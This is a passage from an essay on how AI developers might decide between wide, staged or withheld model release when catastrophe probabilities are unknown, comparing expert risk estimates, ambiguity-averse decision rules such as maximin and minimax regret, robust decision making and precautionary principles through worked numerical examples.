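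Most current AI risk models assume that the stages of an attack are independent. Jackson and colleagues think this is rarely justified, because an AI that can help with one stage can probably help with others. The risk models also omit any routes to disaster that the analysts didn't think of. Participants at the workshop behind Jackson and colleagues' paper suggested that many such estimates are lower bounds on the risk. A lower bound can help a developer compare safeguards, but it can't show that a release is safe. It is also impossible to check these models against past AI catastrophes, as insurers check flood models against past floods.

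In *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025) try to reduce the gaps with a workbook that takes assessors systematically through a system's capabilities, its knowledge and the areas of life it could affect. The results are bands of risk, with the assumptions written down. Many inputs to this kind of analysis still come from expert judgement. Some researchers have used language models to imitate the experts, which is cheaper but relies on AI to judge the danger of AI.

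*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a procedure for finding the missing scenarios. It is modelled on a US government exercise that asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium across part of Atlanta. For AI, an agency would write a detailed story of a catastrophe that has never happened. A separate group of insurance underwriters would estimate how often such an event might occur and how much damage it would do. The agency would combine these figures with estimates for events that have happened, publish the result and repeat the process with a new story.

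The expected loss per year is

λ₁ξ₁ + λ₂ξ₂ + …,

where λ is the yearly frequency of each kind of event and ξ is its average loss. Suppose the underwriters estimate that one scenario has a 1 in 20,000 chance per year of doing $8,000 billion of damage, and another has a 1 in 2,000 chance of doing $500 billion. The expected loss is $400 million + $250 million = $650 million a year. An analyst who counted only catastrophes that had already happened would get zero.

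The calculation requires each average loss to be finite, so it doesn't apply to loss distributions with the fattest tails. It also leaves out anything that nobody has imagined, and Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who have worked through many scenarios may become overconfident about what remains. Carpenter and colleagues allow for errors in the underwriters' loss estimates but assume that these average out to zero, although there is no real event to check the estimates against. A scenario such as a bombing at a named street corner at 11 in the morning will almost certainly never happen exactly as written, so the underwriters must treat it as standing for a class of similar events. If two classes overlap, the calculation counts the same danger twice.

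### The spread of estimates

Individuals disagree even more than the panels do. In *Here's how AI could kill us all*, Scribner (2026) collected several estimates of the chance of doom from AI, including Amodei's 10 to 25 percent, about 20 percent from Elon Musk, and 99.99 percent from the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer, says 10 to 20 percent but calls any such number "a wild guess".

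| Who made the estimate | Event | By | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Catastrophic outcome from AI | Not stated | 10–25% |
| Expert panel, Saeri and colleagues | Over 1 million deaths, $100 billion in losses or similar harm from dangerous capabilities | 2030 | 21.5% (mean) |
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute, rapid progress | Over 10% of people killed within five years | 2100 | 10% (median) |
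| The same panel, slow progress | Over 10% of people killed within five years | 2100 | 2% (median) |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | 3% (median) |
| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | Human extinction from AI | 2100 | 0.38% (median) |

The estimates differ partly because they are for different events. Nolan and Scribner even disagree about what Amodei's estimate measures. Nolan describes it as the chance that AI destroys humanity, and Scribner describes it as the chance of a catastrophic outcome. But the estimates in the last two rows are for the same event and date, and they still differ by a factor of eight.

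### From the whole field to one release

All of these figures cover AI as a whole over years or decades, but a developer needs the risk of one release. If the risk for the whole field is 10 percent and comes entirely from 1,000 independent, equally dangerous releases, each carries a risk of about 1 in 9,500. With only 100 such releases, the risk of each rises to about 1 in 950, and the best choice in the worked example changes from wide to staged release.

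Dividing the risk equally among models is unrealistic. A minor update to an old model may add almost nothing, while the first model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon could account for much of the total. Some of the risk also comes from models that nobody releases. According to Scribner, the 2026 International AI Safety Report judged that the systems of the time could not cause humanity to lose control. A developer can't assume that this holds for a more capable system. Developers' pre-release tests are better evidence about a particular model than any estimate for the field.

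Some people dispute that the probability is tiny. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) calls the claimed probabilities of AI disaster "very far from tiny". If the total risk were 10 percent and a single release accounted for a tenth of it, that release would carry a risk of 1 in 100. In the worked example, wide release would then be worse for society than holding the model back, and showing this would not require arguments about extreme improbability. Someone who shares LeCun's view would expect most releases to carry a risk far below 1 in 10,000, and nobody has evidence that would settle the disagreement.

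### Whether such numbers should guide decisions

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not base policy on estimates of the probability of extinction from AI. They see three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic. A forecaster can point to similar past events, but nothing similar to extinction from AI has happened. A forecaster can also reason from a reliable theory, as with asteroids, but none exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, which they call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

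A good track record on ordinary forecasts is little evidence of skill with rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who is identical except that he never goes below 1 percent. The second would overstate a 1 in 10,000 risk a hundredfold, yet under a common scoring rule it would take about a hundred million forecasts for the first to have a 95 percent chance of scoring better. Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasts of AI risk run too high, because people who worry about it are more likely to join the field.

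Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is partly about legitimacy. A government that restricts open models burdens people who may reasonably reject the forecast, so it owes them a justification that the forecasters can't provide. A reader commenting on the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be sure that restricting AI would increase it, as they say it probably would.

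The argument about legitimacy is weak against a developer that holds back its own model, because the developer restricts nobody else's freedom to build one. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves accept that forecasts may help companies and other private decision-makers. But their doubts about accuracy do apply to developers, since a company that announced a risk of 1 in 10,000 could not show that the true figure wasn't ten times higher or lower.

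The usual reply is that a developer must decide anyway, since doing nothing is also a choice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers warned against the launch without large statistical trials. Risk managers routinely work with rough and disputed probabilities. In the worked example, a developer that chose wide release for society's benefit would be acting as if the risk were below 1 in 996, even if it refused to name a number. Stating the estimate at least lets other people challenge it.

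A choice implies a probability estimate only for someone who maximises expected value. A developer that can say only that the risk is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 could instead use a decision rule that works with the whole range. Picking a single figure from that range would decide whether to release the model widely, because wide release would leave society $40 billion worse off on balance at 1 in 100 and $59 billion better off at 1 in 10,000.

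## Robust rules for unknown probabilities

Decision theorists have devised rules that use a range of probabilities, or none. Much of this research responds to a puzzle about coloured balls that an analyst at the RAND Corporation published in 1961.

### Ellsberg's urns

Someone who prefers $45 for certain to a known 50 percent chance of $100 is averse to risk. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, described a separate aversion to unknown probabilities. In his example, two urns each hold 100 balls that are either red or black. One urn has 50 of each colour, and the player doesn't know the mix in the other. A player who draws the winning colour gets $100. Most of the people Ellsberg asked preferred to draw from the known urn both when red was the winning colour and when black was.

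No set of probabilities fits both answers. The first implies that red has less than a 50 percent chance in the unknown urn, and the second implies the same about black, yet the two chances must add up to 100 percent. Risk aversion can't explain the pattern, because both urns pay either $100 or nothing. These people were averse to ambiguity, meaning that they disliked not knowing the odds.

Another of Ellsberg's problems uses a single urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people prefer betting on red to betting on black, but prefer "black or yellow" to "red or yellow". Adding yellow improves both bets by the same amount, so anyone who maximises expected value and prefers red to black should also prefer "red or yellow" to "black or yellow". Leonard Savage, whose theory of expected utility dominated the field, had made this requirement an axiom, but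 he violated it himself when Ellsberg tried the bets on him.

Ellsberg thought that many people faced with ambiguity act as if the worst were somewhat more likely than their best estimate, but not certain. A minority preferred the urn with the unknown mix of colors, and he considered them just as reasonable.

### Four rules on one example

The worked example has so far assumed that society keeps the gains from a release even after a catastrophe, which is why holding back could never win. Suppose instead that a catastrophe cancels the gains. Wide release then gives society $60 billion if the model is safe and costs it $10,000 billion if not. Staged release gives $50 billion if the model is safe and costs $40 billion if not, and holding back gives nothing either way. The change hardly affects the comparison of expected values, which still favours wide release when the risk is below 1 in 997.

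Maximin, which the statistician Abraham Wald applied to decisions of this kind in 1950, compares only the worst outcome of each option. These are −10,000 for wide release, −40 for staged release and 0 for holding back, so a developer following maximin holds the model back. If society kept the $50 billion of benefits after a disaster, the developer would choose staged release instead, even though this would barely change the expected values.

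Minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, compares each option with the best one in hindsight. If the model is safe, wide release is best, and staged release falls short of it by $10 billion and holding back by $60 billion. If the model is catastrophic, holding back is best, and wide release falls short of it by $10,000 billion and staged release by $40 billion. The largest regret is therefore $10,000 billion for wide release, $40 billion for staged release and $60 billion for holding back, so the developer chooses staged release, which has the smallest. The margin is thin, because the developer would hold back instead if a catastrophe under staged release cost more than $60 billion.

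Neither rule uses probabilities, so neither can take account of evidence that a catastrophe is unlikely. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, bring some of that evidence back in. The decision-maker starts with a set C of probabilities that it considers possible. It calculates each option's expected utility under every probability in C, keeps the lowest result, and picks the option for which that lowest result is highest. In symbols, it maximises

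min over p in C of E_p[u],

where E_p[u] is the expected utility if p is the true probability. In the 90-ball urn, the chance of black could be anything from zero to two-thirds. A $100 bet on red is worth $33.33 in expectation, while a bet on black could be worth nothing. "Black or yellow" is worth $66.67 whatever the mix, while "red or yellow" could be worth as little as $33.33. The rule therefore reproduces both of the common choices.

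Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that anyone whose preferences satisfy a short list of axioms must act as if they follow this rule. Under the most distinctive axiom, which concerns hedging, a mixture of two options that seem equally good must be at least as good as either. In the unknown urn, for example, a player can toss a fair coin to decide which colour to back. This gives a 50 percent chance of winning whatever the mix of colours in the urn, so an ambiguity-averse player prefers it to backing either colour outright.

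Suppose the developer admits every probability from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100, and measures utility in dollars. Both kinds of release look worst at 1 in 100. There, wide release is worth

(0.99 × 60) − (0.01 × 10,000) = −$40.6 billion,

and staged release is worth (0.99 × 50) − (0.01 × 40) = $49.1 billion. The developer chooses staged release.

| Rule | Wide release | Staged release | Holding back | Choice |
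|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value at 1 in 10,000 | 59.0 | 50.0 | 0 | Wide release |
| Maximin (worst outcome) | −10,000 | −40 | 0 | Holding back |
| Minimax regret (largest regret) | 10,000 | 40 | 60 | Staged release |
| Maxmin expected utility (lowest expected value) | −40.6 | 49.1 | 0 | Staged release |

In this example, maxmin expected utility amounts to calculating expected value with the highest probability in the developer's range. The rule selects wide release only if that probability is below 1 in 997, and holding back only if it is above about 56 percent. If the range runs from 0 to 1, the rule is equivalent to maximin.

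### Less extreme pessimism

A developer may want to be cautious without basing the decision only on the worst case. The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested giving a weight α to an option's best outcome and 1 − α to its worst. Staged release then scores 50α − 40(1 − α), which is above zero when α is more than 44 percent. Wide release scores higher than staged release only when α is more than 99.9 percent. With just two possible outcomes, however, α works exactly like the probability that the model is safe, so a developer that doesn't know the probability has no better way of knowing α.

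Hurwicz's weights are more useful when the developer applies them to the best and worst expected values across a range of probabilities. If the probability of catastrophe is between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100, the rule favors wide release only when the weight on the best case is above about 90 percent. Ellsberg's rule is similar but replaces the best case with the best estimate, weighted by the developer's confidence in it. If the best estimate is 1 in 10,000, this rule favors wide release only when that confidence is above about 91 percent.

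These rules look at one or two points in the range and ignore everything between. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, use all of it. The decision-maker gives each possible probability its own weight μ, calculates the expected utility under each, and passes the results through a function φ before averaging:

V = μ₁φ(E₁) + μ₂φ(E₂) + …

If φ is a straight line, this is ordinary expected utility. If φ curves so that low values count for more than high ones, the decision-maker is averse to ambiguity. The model represents beliefs separately, with the weights μ, so two people can hold the same beliefs and differ only in how much they mind ambiguity.

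Suppose the developer is 95 percent sure that the risk is 1 in 10,000 but gives a 5 percent chance to its being 1 in 100. The average risk is about 1 in 1,700, and wide release has an expected value of $54.0 billion, compared with $49.9 billion for staged release. Aversion to ambiguity can be represented by φ(x) = −e^(−ax), where x is expected value in billions of dollars and a larger a means more aversion. If a is 0.01, an option with even odds of having an expected value of $0 or $100 billion is worth $38 billion instead of $50 billion. Wide release is then worth as much as a certain $50.8 billion and is still the better choice. If a is 0.02, the option with even odds is worth $28 billion, wide release falls to $45.2 billion, and staged release becomes the better choice. As a grows without limit, only the worst expected value counts, so Klibanoff and colleagues treat maxmin expected utility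 as the extreme case of their model.

The 95 and 5 percent are hard to justify, because a developer that doesn't trust its estimate of the risk has little reason to trust the probabilities it assigns to different estimates. It may still find those probabilities easier to judge, since it can at least compare the chance that a safety argument is flawed with how often other arguments have turned out to be flawed.

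Hansen, Sargent and colleagues (2004), in *Robust Control and Model Misspecification*, start from a single reference model that the decision-maker uses but doesn't fully believe. Imagine an opponent who can replace the reference probability p₀ with any worse probability p, but has to pay for the change. The developer values each option at

min over p of [E_p[u] + θ × R(p, p₀)],

where R is relative entropy, a measure of how far p departs from p₀. For a single yes-or-no event,

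R = p ln(p/p₀) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − p₀)).

θ sets the opponent's penalty for departing from the reference model, so a developer that trusts its reference model a lot uses a high θ. If the reference risk is 1 in 10,000 and θ is 5,000, the opponent raises the risk of wide release only to about 1 in 1,340. Wide release is then worth $56.8 billion, including the penalty, and remains the best choice. If θ is 2,000, the opponent raises the risk to about 1 in 66, the value drops to $29.8 billion, and staged release is better.

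In a later paper, *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification*, Hansen and Sargent distinguish doubt about which of several models to believe from doubt about whether any of them is right. A developer can have both doubts. For example, two teams may disagree about how often a safeguard fails, and both may have overlooked a way to bypass it.

### Aversion to known risks

A developer could know that the risk was exactly 1 in 10,000 and still think that expected value gives the catastrophe too little weight. Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, defends a rule for this situation. Risk-weighted expected utility starts with an option's worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a function r of the probability of getting at least that improvement. With two outcomes,

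value = worst + r(probability of the better outcome) × (better − worst).

If r(p) = p, this is expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements that aren't certain count for less. In Buchak's example, someone must choose between a dull job with a utility of 4 and a risky start-up whose expected utility is 4.01. With r(p) = p² the start-up is worth only 3.10, so this person takes the dull job.

In the release example, squaring roughly doubles the weight of a small risk, so the developer would choose wide release only if the risk were below about 1 in 2,000, instead of 1 in 997. At 1 in 10,000 it would still release widely unless the function were at least as steep as r(p) = p¹¹. Buchak argues that different people may reasonably have different attitudes to risk. That makes the rule harder to apply to a release, because the developer would be choosing r on behalf of everyone it endangers.

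The rule also requires a single probability for each outcome, so it does not handle ambiguity. A developer with only a range of probabilities would have to combine it with one of the other rules.

### Robust decision making

Every rule so far picks one option from a list. In robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, analysts use a computer to find when each option fails, then try to design a better one. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as improving decisions rather than predictions. According to RAND, planners use it for water supplies, energy and coastal protection, where the people involved don't know or can't agree on how actions lead to consequences or how likely those consequences are.

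Robust decision making grew out of an argument about war games. In 1982, as a British fleet sailed for the Falkland Islands, sceptics at RAND challenged their colleagues to predict the coming war with their combat simulations. The modellers declined, saying that the simulations offered insight, not predictions, and the sceptics questioned how useful that insight was. With robust decision making, analysts can still use a model that is too poor to forecast anything to find out which plans fail under which assumptions.

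It has five steps, which analysts repeat as they learn more:

1. The people with a stake in the decision agree on their aims, the options, the uncertain quantities and a model connecting them.
2. The computer runs every option through a large number of possible futures.
3. Analysts search the results for the conditions that separate an option's successes from its failures.
4. They show what each option gives up, and how likely the bad conditions would have to be for another option to be better.
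5. They design new options to deal with the failures. These usually combine a first move, signs to watch for, and a planned response to each sign.

Suppose, in a simplified release decision, that the harm from a catastrophe under wide release could be $1,000 billion, $10,000 billion or $100,000 billion, that its probability could be 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100, and that everything else stays the same. Wide release has the highest expected value in nine of the 12 combinations. It falls about $90 billion short of staged release in two of the others and almost $990 billion short in the last, while staged release is never more than $10 billion behind.

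In the third step, the developer would find that wide release does worse whenever expected harm exceeds about $10 billion. In the fourth, it would work out how likely those futures have to be for wide release to do worse on average. If the nine good futures are equally likely and so are the three bad ones, wide release is better on average only if the combined chance of the bad ones is below about 1.6 percent. People who disagree about almost everything else may agree that the chance is higher. In the fifth step, the developer might arrive at a staged release that widens after six months if the tests and monitoring go well, which was also the best plan in the analysis of how much waiting was worth.

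Robust decision making still requires a criterion for comparing options. Counting the futures in which an option comes first favors wide release, nine to three, but counting those in which it comes within $15 billion of the best option favors staged release, 12 to nine. The method leaves the choice of criterion for the participants to discuss, and sometimes that choice doesn't change the recommendation. When RAND researchers compared carbon taxes, technology subsidies, both and neither across a large set of simulated futures, the combination was robust on more than one criterion.

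### Which probabilities and options count

When a developer uses maxmin expected utility, whoever sets the top of its probability range effectively makes the decision. If the range stops at 1 in 1,000, wide release narrowly wins, with a lowest expected value of $49.94 billion against $49.91 billion for staged release. If it extends to 1 in 100, staged release wins by almost $90 billion. If someone persuades the developer to include a probability of 60 percent, it must hold the model back. Klibanoff and colleagues add that the range mixes the developer's beliefs with its attitude to uncertainty. A wide range may mean that the developer has little information, or that it has plenty and is very cautious.

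One reply is to give extreme probabilities less weight instead of arguing about whether to include them. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (Halpern and Leung, 2013) applies this to regret, choosing the option whose largest weighted expected regret is smallest. Suppose the developer gives a risk of 1 in 10,000 the full weight of 1 and a risk of 1 in 100 a weight of 0.05. At 1 in 100, wide release has an expected regret of $100 billion (a 1 percent chance of doing $10,000 billion worse than staged release), which the weight reduces to $5 billion. At 1 in 10,000, staged release has an expected regret of about $10 billion. The developer therefore chooses wide release, but would switch to staged release if it gave the higher risk a weight above about 0.1. People may still disagree about the weight, but small disagreements no longer overturn the decision, as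 they can when the dispute is over where a range of probabilities ends.

A long enough record of safe releases could also narrow the range, but no developer has one, so for now the top of the range reflects judgement.

Minimax regret is also sensitive to the list of options. Suppose the developer could also hold the model back and spend $20 billion on public defences, which would prevent $50 billion of harm from similar models if this one is dangerous. This new option yields −$20 billion if the model is safe and +$30 billion if it is catastrophic. Staged release now falls $70 billion short of the best option in a catastrophe, so its largest regret rises from $40 billion to $70 billion. The largest regret is still $60 billion for holding back without the defences, and it is $80 billion for the new option. The developer therefore switches from staged release to holding back, even though it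 rejects the new option.

Economists call this a failure of the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Stoye (2011), in *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences*, treats such failures as the behaviour by which we can recognise ambiguity. A supporter of minimax regret can also say that the defences weren't irrelevant, because their existence shows that staged release gives up more than the developer had realised. That is a fair answer when the extra option is real, but a poor one when somebody adds an option to change the result. A developer that used minimax regret would therefore need to settle its list of options before seeing the numbers.

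### Changing course after new information

Ambiguity aversion can also make people abandon their own plans. Suppose someone has bet on "black or yellow" in the 90-ball urn, and then learns that the ball isn't yellow. The chance of red is now between one-third and 1, and the chance of black is between zero and two-thirds. Red has the better worst case, so the person wants to switch to it. But switching whenever the ball isn't yellow amounts to betting on "red or yellow", which this person had rejected. Someone who expected to switch would pay to avoid learning whether the ball is yellow.

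Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, consider such behaviour absurd and conclude that Ellsberg's choices are mistakes. They also respond to people who promise to stick to their plans. Suppose that, before the draw, a player can pay a fee to win if the ball is yellow as well as if it is the colour they choose. Someone who pays plans to choose black, and someone who doesn't pay plans to choose red. If the player then learns that the ball isn't yellow, the fee is gone and doesn't affect what they can still win. Yet people who stick to their plans will bet on different colours depending on whether they paid it.

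A safety test can create the same problem for a developer. Suppose the developer is confident that the risk is 1 in 1,500, which makes wide release the best choice. A new test has two possible results. Safe models are equally likely to get either, but nobody knows how likely a catastrophic model is to get each. After either result, the risk could be anywhere from zero to about 1 in 750, so a developer using maxmin expected utility switches to staged release. By its original estimate, this costs society more than $3 billion. A developer that foresaw this would prefer not to run the test.

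Hill (2020), in *Dynamic consistency and ambiguity*, replies that consistency applies only to plans for situations that people expect. If the developer never expected this test, its earlier preference for wide release wasn't a plan for what to do after a particular result, so it has not contradicted itself. If it did expect this test, Hill proves that its beliefs must be "rectangular". Roughly, the developer must be able to combine any risk it would consider possible after one result with any risk it would consider possible after the other. In the example, the overall risk could then be anything up to about 1 in 750, so the developer chooses staged release from the start and never changes its mind. However, it can no longer be confident of the 1 in 1,500 figure.

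Hill also argues that an ambiguity-averse person turns down information only when accepting it would spoil other information they expected to receive. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, accepts that people may refuse free information, but sees this as a natural trade-off under ambiguity, not as irrational. In practice, a developer can address the problem by writing down before a test which result will lead to which release. The developer is then still open to the objection about the fee, but keeping to an outdated plan is a smaller fault than avoiding a safety test.

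Al-Najjar and Weinstein themselves regard ambiguity aversion as rational when an opponent can change the odds. They think people prefer the urn with known odds because, in ordinary life, an unknown bet often comes from someone who has rigged it. This supports pessimism about misuse, because people who want to misuse a model look for whichever weakness the developer's tests missed. The argument is weaker for accidents, which nobody is trying to cause.

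### When one scenario decides everything

Maximin ignores how unlikely the worst outcome is, so a single terrible scenario can determine the choice. It also can't rank the three options if the developer thinks humanity might die out whatever the developer does, because all three then have the same worst outcome. Puppe and Schlag (2006) show that when every payoff in some states is lower than every payoff in the others, a decision-maker can ignore those bad states without violating the usual axioms for maximin. That would remove the unavoidable extinction from the calculation, but not the catastrophe in the worked example, where holding back gives zero whether or not the model is dangerous, so the payoffs in the two states overlap.

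Minimax regret handles unavoidable disasters better. If a disaster would be equally bad whatever the developer does, no option has any regret in that scenario, so it doesn't affect the choice. This fits Nordhaus's point that a decision should depend only on the part of the tail it can change. But if wide and staged release could both cause a loss with no upper limit, both have unlimited regret, and the rule requires the developer to hold the model back, however small the chance of that loss. Maxmin expected utility gives the same answer if the expected loss is infinite at any probability in the range.

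Some of the graded rules are even more sensitive to the size of the harm than expected value is. In Hansen and Sargent's method, the imaginary opponent's penalty depends on how much it changes the probability, not on how large the harm is. If the harm from wide release rose tenfold to $100,000 billion, with θ still at 5,000, the probability the opponent chooses would rise from about 1 in 1,340 to more than 99.99 percent.

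A developer can limit the damage by capping how bad an outcome can count as, but further deaths near the cap would then count for little. The developer can also use robust decision making, judging an option by how often it does acceptably well instead of how badly it could do. In the 12 futures above, raising the largest harm to $1 million billion would make the failures of wide release much worse but would hardly change their number. This protects the decision from a single invented scenario, but a developer who counts futures this way would treat the loss of a few hundred billion dollars and the end of humanity as one failure each.

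## Precautionary rules and fixed risk limits

Environmental regulators had to act without reliable probabilities long before AI developers did. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, officials often ignored warnings about substances such as asbestos until scientists had proved a link to disease, too late to prevent severe damage. Since the 1980s, governments have responded by writing precautionary principles into treaties. These rules call for protective action against grave harm before anyone knows its probability.

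### Weak and strong versions

The Rio Declaration of 1992 contains a weak version of the precautionary principle. It says that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The Wingspread Statement, which about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists drew up in 1998, is stronger. It calls for precautions even when nobody has fully established cause and effect, and it puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. It also requires an open and democratic process that considers every alternative, including doing nothing.

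The Rio version would stop a developer from releasing a model without a cheap safeguard just because nobody had proved that the model could help someone make a weapon. Under the Wingspread version, the developer would have to show that wide release was safe enough and explain why it had rejected the alternatives. How strict this requirement is depends on the standard of proof. Developers have too few past releases to prove from experience that the risk is tiny, so requiring near-certainty would rule out wide release.

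Critics call weak versions of the precautionary principle trivial because no reasonable person insists on complete certainty before taking precautions. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher Daniel Steel replies that a weak version still excludes any decision rule that lets scientific uncertainty block precautions. It would exclude, for example, a company policy of adding safeguards only after scientists agree that a model is dangerous. Steel's stronger versions have three adjustable parts: how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence for it must be, and what precaution follows.

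### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

Maximin, which picks the option with the least bad worst outcome, looks like a natural way to make precaution exact. But it can require people to give up large benefits to avoid a slightly worse outcome. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner (2004) therefore restricts it to situations that satisfy conditions taken from John Rawls. A later version, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, has four:

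1. The decision-makers can't know the probabilities, or can know them only very insecurely.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable possible outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic.

Gardiner argued that climate change meets the conditions for a precautionary rule because nobody knew the probability of abrupt change, some possible outcomes were catastrophic, and stabilising emissions would cost an estimated 2 percent of world production.

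A choice between wide and staged release also fits these conditions quite well. Estimates of the risk are unreliable. In the worked example, choosing staged release gives up $10 billion of benefits, about 0.01% of a year's world output. Wide release could do damage equivalent to about 700,000 deaths, which most people would call unacceptable. The condition that the threat be realistic is the hardest to judge. Hopster explains that it is meant to exclude imagined catastrophes, and that the philosopher Henry Shue calls it an "anti-paranoia requirement". A developer's threat meets the condition if tests show that its model helps novices with part of a known kind of attack, but not if someone merely suggests that the model might kill everyone.

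Gardiner's principle gives much less support to holding the model back. Under unrestricted maximin, holding back is the best option when a catastrophe cancels the gains, because staged release could lose $40 billion. But a bad hurricane can do as much damage, and few people would call a loss of that size unacceptable in Gardiner's sense. Holding back is also not perfectly safe, and it gives up another $50 billion of benefits, which would matter a great deal to patients waiting for a drug the model might help find.

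Steel objects that Gardiner's conditions describe easy decisions, in which many other rules agree with maximin. The worked example supports this objection, because minimax regret and maxmin expected utility also favoured staged release. Gardiner's principle gives no guidance when one of the conditions fails, for instance when wide release would save many lives. Gardiner replies that critics of precaution are often disputing whether the conditions hold. A developer can at least investigate that question, because it concerns evidence and benefits.

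### Catastrophic harm and ruin

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2006), in *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, argues that it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case when a catastrophe is possible. He reasons that people sometimes fail to appreciate the expected value of catastrophic losses, and that politicians put off precautions that cost money now and bring benefits much later. He also relies on the difference between known risks and uncertain ones. A developer that charges itself the full social price has already corrected for underrated losses. It may still be tempted to put off precautions, because this year's accounts will show the revenue lost to a delay but not a disaster the delay prevented.

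Uncertainty about probabilities is only one basis for caution. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes it from risk-avoidance, the attitude behind Buchak's rule. Risk-avoidance can make a developer hesitate even when good evidence has established the probability.

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, defend an absolute rule for a much smaller class of harms, those that cause ruin, meaning a loss with no recovery. They measure harm as destruction added up over the time it lasts. If the destruction lasts forever, the harm is infinite, and any chance of it above zero outweighs every finite benefit. They add that small risks of ruin, each reasonable by itself, make ruin almost certain if people keep taking them. They conclude that people should treat any genuine risk of total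 ruin as if it were inevitable. They would therefore severely limit genetically modified crops, which they consider a risk to the whole world, but not nuclear energy, whose possible harm is more limited and better understood.

The catastrophe in the worked example would probably not count as ruin, because it would cost less than a tenth of a year's world output and the world could recover. Human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI would count.

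Even for those outcomes, a conclusion about a long series of risks doesn't automatically apply to a single one. Ruin becomes certain only if the risk doesn't shrink fast enough from one release to the next. If the first release carried a 1 in 10,000 risk and safety research made each later release half as risky as the one before, the total risk would never exceed 1 in 5,000, however many releases there were. Treating the harm as infinite also brings back the problem of ranking options that all carry some risk of extinction. Taleb and colleagues say some natural risks can be treated as practically zero because the Earth has survived them for 3 billion years. But survival is weak evidence of safety, as Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out about particle colliders, and AI has no such record.

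### Risking other people's lives without asking

Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump a rising drawbridge with a family in the back. The jump would save five minutes and has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the car. Häggström compares the driver with Sam Altman deciding whether to release GPT-5, which was still unreleased when he wrote. The model could do far more good than saving five minutes, but it might put eight billion lives at risk instead of four, and nobody has a reliable estimate of the probability. The driver also asks the passengers first. Häggström thinks all these differences give Altman a stronger duty of restraint than the driver has.

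Expected value doesn't account for whether people agreed to a risk. Sven Ove Hansson, cited in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, objects to adding up costs and benefits without regard to who receives them or whether people took the risk willingly. In the worked example, the developer would bear very little of the harm from wide release, so it would mostly be risking other people's lives and property.

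A doctor can ask each patient for informed consent, but Häggström doubts that this would work for a technology that affects everyone. If each person had a veto, a single refusal could stop any large project. Hansson argues that without a veto, people have no right to opt out, so their consent isn't informed consent. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent through democratic elections in which AI risk is central to the campaigns and voters understand it, but he saw neither condition met in 2025.

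A developer can't hold an election to get the public's consent, and staged release doesn't get it either. The selected users agree to try the model, but a catastrophe could also harm people who didn't. The developer could publish its estimate of the risk and give governments time to object. That would be better than deciding in private, although one country's voters can't consent on behalf of people in other countries.

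### The danger of being careful

Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003) rejects strong versions of the precautionary principle because every option, including inaction, creates some risk to health or the environment, so a rule against creating such risks forbids every option. Stewart's *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (2024) raises the same problem for AI, asking whether slowing research would help to prevent human extinction or would delay large improvements in millions of lives. If a model could speed up the search for new drugs, people might die because a developer withheld it. A rule against anything that might lead to deaths would then forbid both releasing the model and withholding it.

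One reply is that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. Steel thinks this reply fails for governments, because passing a regulation is also an action and can do harm. It works better for a developer, because releasing a model is an action while declining to release it is an omission, and few people think a company must sell everything it invents. The reply would be weaker if the developer withdrew a model that hospitals already relied on.

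Steel answers that precautions must be proportionate, by which he means consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the precautionary principle that recommends it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means preferring the cheaper of the precautions that pass this test.

Suppose a developer's rule is to avoid anything that could possibly cause 100,000 deaths. The rule excludes wide release, but it also excludes holding the model back, because the model might have helped to stop a pandemic, so it fails the consistency test. Now suppose the rule applies only where there is scientific evidence of the danger, and tests show that the model could help a novice make a pathogen. The developer has no comparable evidence that caution would lead to 100,000 deaths. The loss from the six-month delay in the earlier example was equivalent to about 140 deaths, and a catastrophe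 under staged release would do damage equivalent to about 2,800 deaths. Both are far below the limit, so holding back and staged release now pass. Staged release is more efficient because it gives up $10 billion of benefits instead of $60 billion.

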